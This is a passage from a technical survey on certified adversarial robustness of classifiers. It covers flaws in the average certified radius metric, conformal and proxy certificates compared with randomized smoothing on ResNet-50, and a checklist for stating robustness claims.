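The lack of criteria is a stronger objection, because a valid proof doesn't show which of two systems is better. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers stop using the average certified radius, a common measure. They reached the best average radius on CIFAR-10 without training for robustness on the full data distribution. The average can also mislead when comparing classifiers. Suppose one classifier has certified radii of 0, 0, 0 and 4 on four images, and another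 has 0.9 on all four. The first has the higher average, 1.0 compared with 0.9, but at a required radius of 0.5 it passes on one image and the other passes on all four.

Better proofs can't solve the problem of user expectations. Users may assume that a "certified" answer is correct, but a machine that stamps "standard" on every letter would be certified at any radius. The minimum requirement that Mangal and colleagues defend is a reason to reject classifiers that fail it, but not to trust every classifier that passes. Cullen and colleagues are therefore right that a certificate alone doesn't establish security. Security also requires evidence that attackers will stay within the perturbation set and that the classifier is accurate on the original inputs.

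### Guarantees that hold on average

Some methods make a claim about the true class by averaging over inputs. Conformal prediction returns a set of classes, and uses labelled examples to make the set large enough to contain the true class for, say, 90% of future inputs. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski extend this to altered inputs. One can compute bounds over the inverse set of each received input, or compute them in advance over U(x) around the labelled examples, whose originals are known. Their method needs about 150 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 10,000 for earlier methods. A drawback is that the returned set may contain several classes.

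Zargarbashi and colleagues used averaging to make certificates cheaper. Randomized smoothing took 2,000 passes through the network for each ImageNet photograph, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to certify it. They replace the 1,950 with a "proxy certificate" that takes one pass. It adds noise to the image once and approves the prediction if the score of the chosen class is above a threshold. The guarantee is

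P[f(z) ≠ f(x) and the proxy approves z] ≤ α,

however the attacker chooses z from U(x). The probability is over future clean inputs x, the noise and the images used to set the threshold.

To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred clean images, which don't need labels. If it certifies an image, no permitted change can alter the prediction, so approving that image is safe. If it doesn't, they count any approval by the proxy as a possible error. They choose the lowest threshold that keeps the rate of such approvals below a target. For α = 5%, a radius of 0.14 and noise of σ = 0.5, the target is about 2.7%, because a change of that size can raise a 2.7% approval rate to at most 5%.

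These are the results for a ResNet-50 network:

| Method | Guarantee | Images certified | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | For each image | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | On average | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if the proxy refuses | On average | 72.35% | 829 |

The proxy alone is 39 times as fast as smoothing. It approved 2.29% of images that smoothing had refused to certify, which is within the 5% limit. The combined method's lead of 2.29 points over smoothing comes entirely from these approvals, so it isn't evidence of greater robustness.

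The proxy is less useful at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, it certified 29.01% of images, compared with 54.65% for smoothing, and at 0.75 it certified none. In a test on sorting news articles into four topics, the full certificate covered 89.3% of articles against one inserted token, and the proxy covered 70.7%. Against five inserted tokens, the full certificate covered 14.6% and the proxy covered 4.5%.

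The 5% limit is a share of all images, so the error rate among approved images can be higher. If the proxy approves 56% of all images and wrongly approves 5% of all images, about 9% of its approvals are wrong. The errors may also be concentrated in a few classes. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, smoothing couldn't certify about 12% of the cats and deer that the proxy approved, compared with 4% of the ships.

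An attacker who can choose which inputs to alter can exploit this. Suppose there are 20 equally common classes, and the proxy wrongly approves every altered input in one class and none in the others. Its average error rate is 5%, but attacks on that class always succeed. Randomized smoothing also has a small chance of error, set to 0.1% in these experiments, but that chance comes from the random noise and applies to each input separately, so the attacker can't increase it by picking a particular input.

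Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the proxy for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, or deciding when to run the compute-intensive certificate. The proxy's guarantee also assumes that clean inputs still come from the same distribution as the images used to set the threshold.

### What a robustness claim must state

To let others check a claim of robustness, its author should state:

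- the classifier, including any voting or abstention step;
- the perturbation set, including its norm and radius or its editing rule, the legal range of inputs, and how the set varies from input to input;
- whether the claim concerns clean or received inputs and, for received inputs, whether the proof covers every possible original;
- whether the prediction must only stay the same or must also be right;
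- the test inputs and the share that passed at the stated radius;
- whether the evidence is a failed attack or a proof, and whether a proof allows for rounding errors;
- any chance of error, and whether it applies to each input or only on average;
- what the system does when a check fails, and how often this happens with clean inputs;
- for a security claim, who the attacker is and why that attacker would stay within the set.
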